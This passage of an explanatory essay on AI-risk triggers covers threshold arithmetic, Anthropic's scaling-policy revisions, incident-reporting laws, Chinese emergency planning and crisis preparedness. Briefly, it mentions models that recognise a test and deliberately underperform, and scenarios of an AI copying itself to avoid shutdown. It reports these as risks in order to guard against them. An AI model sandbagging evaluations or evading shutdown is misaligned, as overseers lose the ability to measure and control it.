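If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a late warning does 10, the total harm per 100 models is 41 with the threshold at 40, 33.5 at 60 and 52.7 at 80, so 60 is the best of the three. If a late warning does 50 units of harm, the totals are 61, 113.5 and 252.7, and the regulator should choose 40. In general, 40 is best if a late warning does more than 15 times as much harm as a needless pause, and 80 is best if it does less than 3.6 times as much.

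People may therefore agree completely about the test but disagree about the threshold, only because they differ on how bad a late warning would be.

With the threshold at 40, about 79% of the pauses are needless, close to the 75% of American tornado warnings that are false. A regulator who fears a catastrophe should expect most alarms to be false and tell people so beforehand. Otherwise the first few needless pauses will look like evidence that the test doesn't work.

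The best threshold also changes with the technology. If 30 models in every 100 were dangerous and a late warning still counted as 10, the totals would be 43, 70.5 and about 152, so the regulator should lower the threshold from 60 to 40.

A two-step alarm is often better than a single threshold. Suppose a score of 40 leads only to further tests, which add a loss of 0.1 per model. The tests clear 80% of the safe models and wrongly clear 5% of the dangerous ones, and the regulator pauses the rest. If 10 in 100 models are dangerous and a late warning counts as a loss of 10, the total loss falls to about 21.5, compared with 33.5 for the best single threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

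Nobody knows these rates for real AI models, because nobody has a large collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe. Even a model's score can depend on the software used with it. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 would fall on opposite sides of an 80% threshold.

### A company's thresholds in practice

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first AI safety policy built around thresholds set in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies with similar policies by December 2025. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies had promised to publish one, but eight of them had not done so.

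Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy named levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company was to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It treated the threshold as crossed and introduced the stricter safeguards, so a trigger agreed in advance did affect the company's actions.

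Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the changes. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

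Anthropic also thought it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises gradually without reaching a clear point at which anyone has to stop. GovAI has some sympathy for the company, since it considers admitting a constraint more honest than keeping a promise on paper and then breaking it. But it worries that other companies will weaken their own policies in response.

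Critics of triggers agreed in advance say that people revise them just as the triggers are about to be met. Anthropic's changes partly support this claim.

| Date | Change | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more tests, no longer to automatic safeguards | Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level first chosen, did not need them |
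| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Anthropic brought that standard into force the same month |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped | Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research |
| July 2026 | Automated research counts only if overall progress speeds up, not if it merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere | Anthropic's models were close to the threshold, or past it |

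The last entry relies partly on METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The revised definition had taken effect a week earlier.

Honest corrections will also cluster around the moment when a threshold matters, because people discover what is wrong with a definition when they have to apply it. The direction of the changes is more informative, since someone who is only correcting mistakes should sometimes make the rules stricter. Most of the changes in the table made the policy less demanding, although Anthropic did make it stricter in March 2025 by adding a threshold for helping state weapons programmes.

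In November 2026, however, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research, although it could probably have avoided making that declaration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

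The declaration did not automatically stop anything. Under the policy, Anthropic must delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures catch up. It is unclear how much the threshold contributed to that decision.

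Another clause commits Anthropic to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show the risk is contained. If every company adopted this clause, they could all take precautions together, or all wait for another company to start. Ann and Ben faced the same two possible outcomes in the meeting about their project.

### Making triggers harder to revise or game

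Limits on how a company can change its rules would make it harder to loosen them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's board can approve a change, and the company need only publish it by the day it takes effect. If looser thresholds took effect only after six months and stricter ones immediately, the company could still correct real mistakes but could not easily avoid a trigger that was about to be met. Outsiders could also be given a veto, but they would need enough access to judge whether a correction was honest.

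Tests can also understate what a model can do. A developer may choose easy tests or make little effort to get the model's best performance, even without intending to cheat. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. It thought the resulting risk was low. More capable models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. In the invented example, if such problems cut the share of dangerous models caught at a threshold of 60 from 80% to 50%, late warnings would rise from two to five per 100 models.

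Outside testers and secret questions make the tests harder to game. A regulator can also reverse the burden of proof, so that safeguards apply unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway because the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. Reversing the burden leads to more needless precautions, so it suits responses that cause little disruption better than long pauses.

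### Reporting deadlines and emergency plans

The triggers governments have written into law mostly require companies to report incidents, which is much easier to agree on than a pause. California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

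AI agents act quickly, as they did in the July 2026 incident. If a developer took the full 15 days to report a similar attack, officials might not learn of it until it was over. A shorter deadline gives them a chance to warn other targets, but the first report will contain more mistakes.

These laws also have limited power to create common knowledge, because companies report to officials rather than the public. Their penalties are small for the largest companies. According to Zhang and colleagues, fines reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

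China has planned for AI emergencies within a system it built for other disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that require monitoring. Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity for generative AI incidents and advise companies on what to do before, during and after an incident.

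Zhang and colleagues point out that most Chinese rules still concern harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. The closest thing to a catastrophic trigger is a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. When a model approaches a "yellow line", developers add precautions and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, they may have to restrict its development or release. Zhang and colleagues want China to make such policies compulsory, partly because Anthropic's revision shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

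In early 2026, Chinese regulators acted quickly without a catastrophic trigger. After companies and local governments rapidly adopted an AI agent called OpenClaw, central authorities restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms. They were worried mainly about data security, and officials warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete important emails and files.

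Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans to help organisations coordinate their responses. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a rogue system. It could reward good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts.

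Participants would see in the registry how others intend to respond, which the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could only guess from pledges. But companies might still file vague plans, and publishing detailed ones could help an attacker. Mengesha therefore suggests that the list of emergencies could be public while the plans stay restricted, which would build confidence among the participants but not in the wider population.

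### Making private judgement public

People can also agree in advance on what would change their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They expected to raise this to 1% if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected to raise it only to about 0.25% after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion in damage.

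Anyone who expects a deadly accident to persuade these sceptics can therefore learn beforehand that it probably won't. But people may misjudge how they would react to a real disaster. A survey should also ask what they would support at their new estimate, since someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of human extinction may already want compulsory testing. If legislators answered such questions in public, they would find it harder to dismiss the event as uninformative afterwards.

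Anonymous surveys can reveal worries that people won't express under their own names. In a small company, even an anonymous answer may feel risky, so the surveyor can add random noise. Each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that any particular employee is worried. If 65% of the staff say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully. Since 15 is 30% of 50, about 30% of the staff are worried.

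The noise makes the estimate less precise: with 200 employees, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The company should also commit to publishing the results on a fixed date, or managers could release only the reassuring ones. Published results would give cautious people something impersonal to cite, as Grace thinks fire alarms do.

If a joint statement takes effect only once enough people have signed, nobody has to take the risk of going first. For example, employees could each privately tell a trusted organiser how many others would have to sign before they would. The organiser then finds the largest group in which everyone's minimum is met and publishes all the names at once. If no such group exists, nobody else learns who was willing to sign.

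An organiser could have collected all 100 signatures in Granovetter's second crowd, where the riot stopped after one person. The method reveals existing agreement that people cannot reach one at a time, rather than persuading anyone new.

Governments use a similar device in treaties. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the gases it controlled. This reassured each government that it would not be the only one restricting its industry.

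A conditional statement needs an organiser everyone trusts, because a leaked list would expose the people it was meant to protect. Signatories can also set their minimums too high, hoping that others will take more of the risk. And a published statement doesn't commit its signatories to any action. A pledge to stop work once 60% of a team had signed would put more pressure on an employer, but fewer people would probably sign it.

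### Waiting for the trigger

People can use a trigger as an excuse to do nothing until it fires. In the example with a threshold of 60, a developer whose model scores 59 has met all its obligations, even if the model is almost certainly more dangerous than one that scored 30. Anthropic ran into a related problem. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. By February 2026 it had concluded that governments do not automatically act when AI crosses thresholds.

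People can also delay when no trigger has been agreed, and then nobody can show that they have waited too long. Some work can be scheduled by date rather than tied to a trigger. For example, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, regardless of what the models can do. Its policy also allows it to pause before any threshold requires it to.

Governments can also prepare before they agree on a threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. For example, officials can already ask who would detect a model that had copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would allow the government to shut it down. They can answer these questions without forecasting when this will happen.

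The researchers criticise planning that concentrates on the likeliest danger. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that spreads widely through people without symptoms. To avoid a similar mistake, the researchers vary each kind of AI emergency along three dimensions, such as whether somebody intended it. Each dimension has two options, which gives eight scenarios for each kind of emergency. They then rate how useful different government capabilities would be in each scenario.

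In a pilot study, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy the team considered. If a fuller study confirmed this, governments that disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is could still agree on which capabilities to build first. The evidence is very preliminary, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each.

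Some scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, its chance of having all 12 ready would be only 28%.
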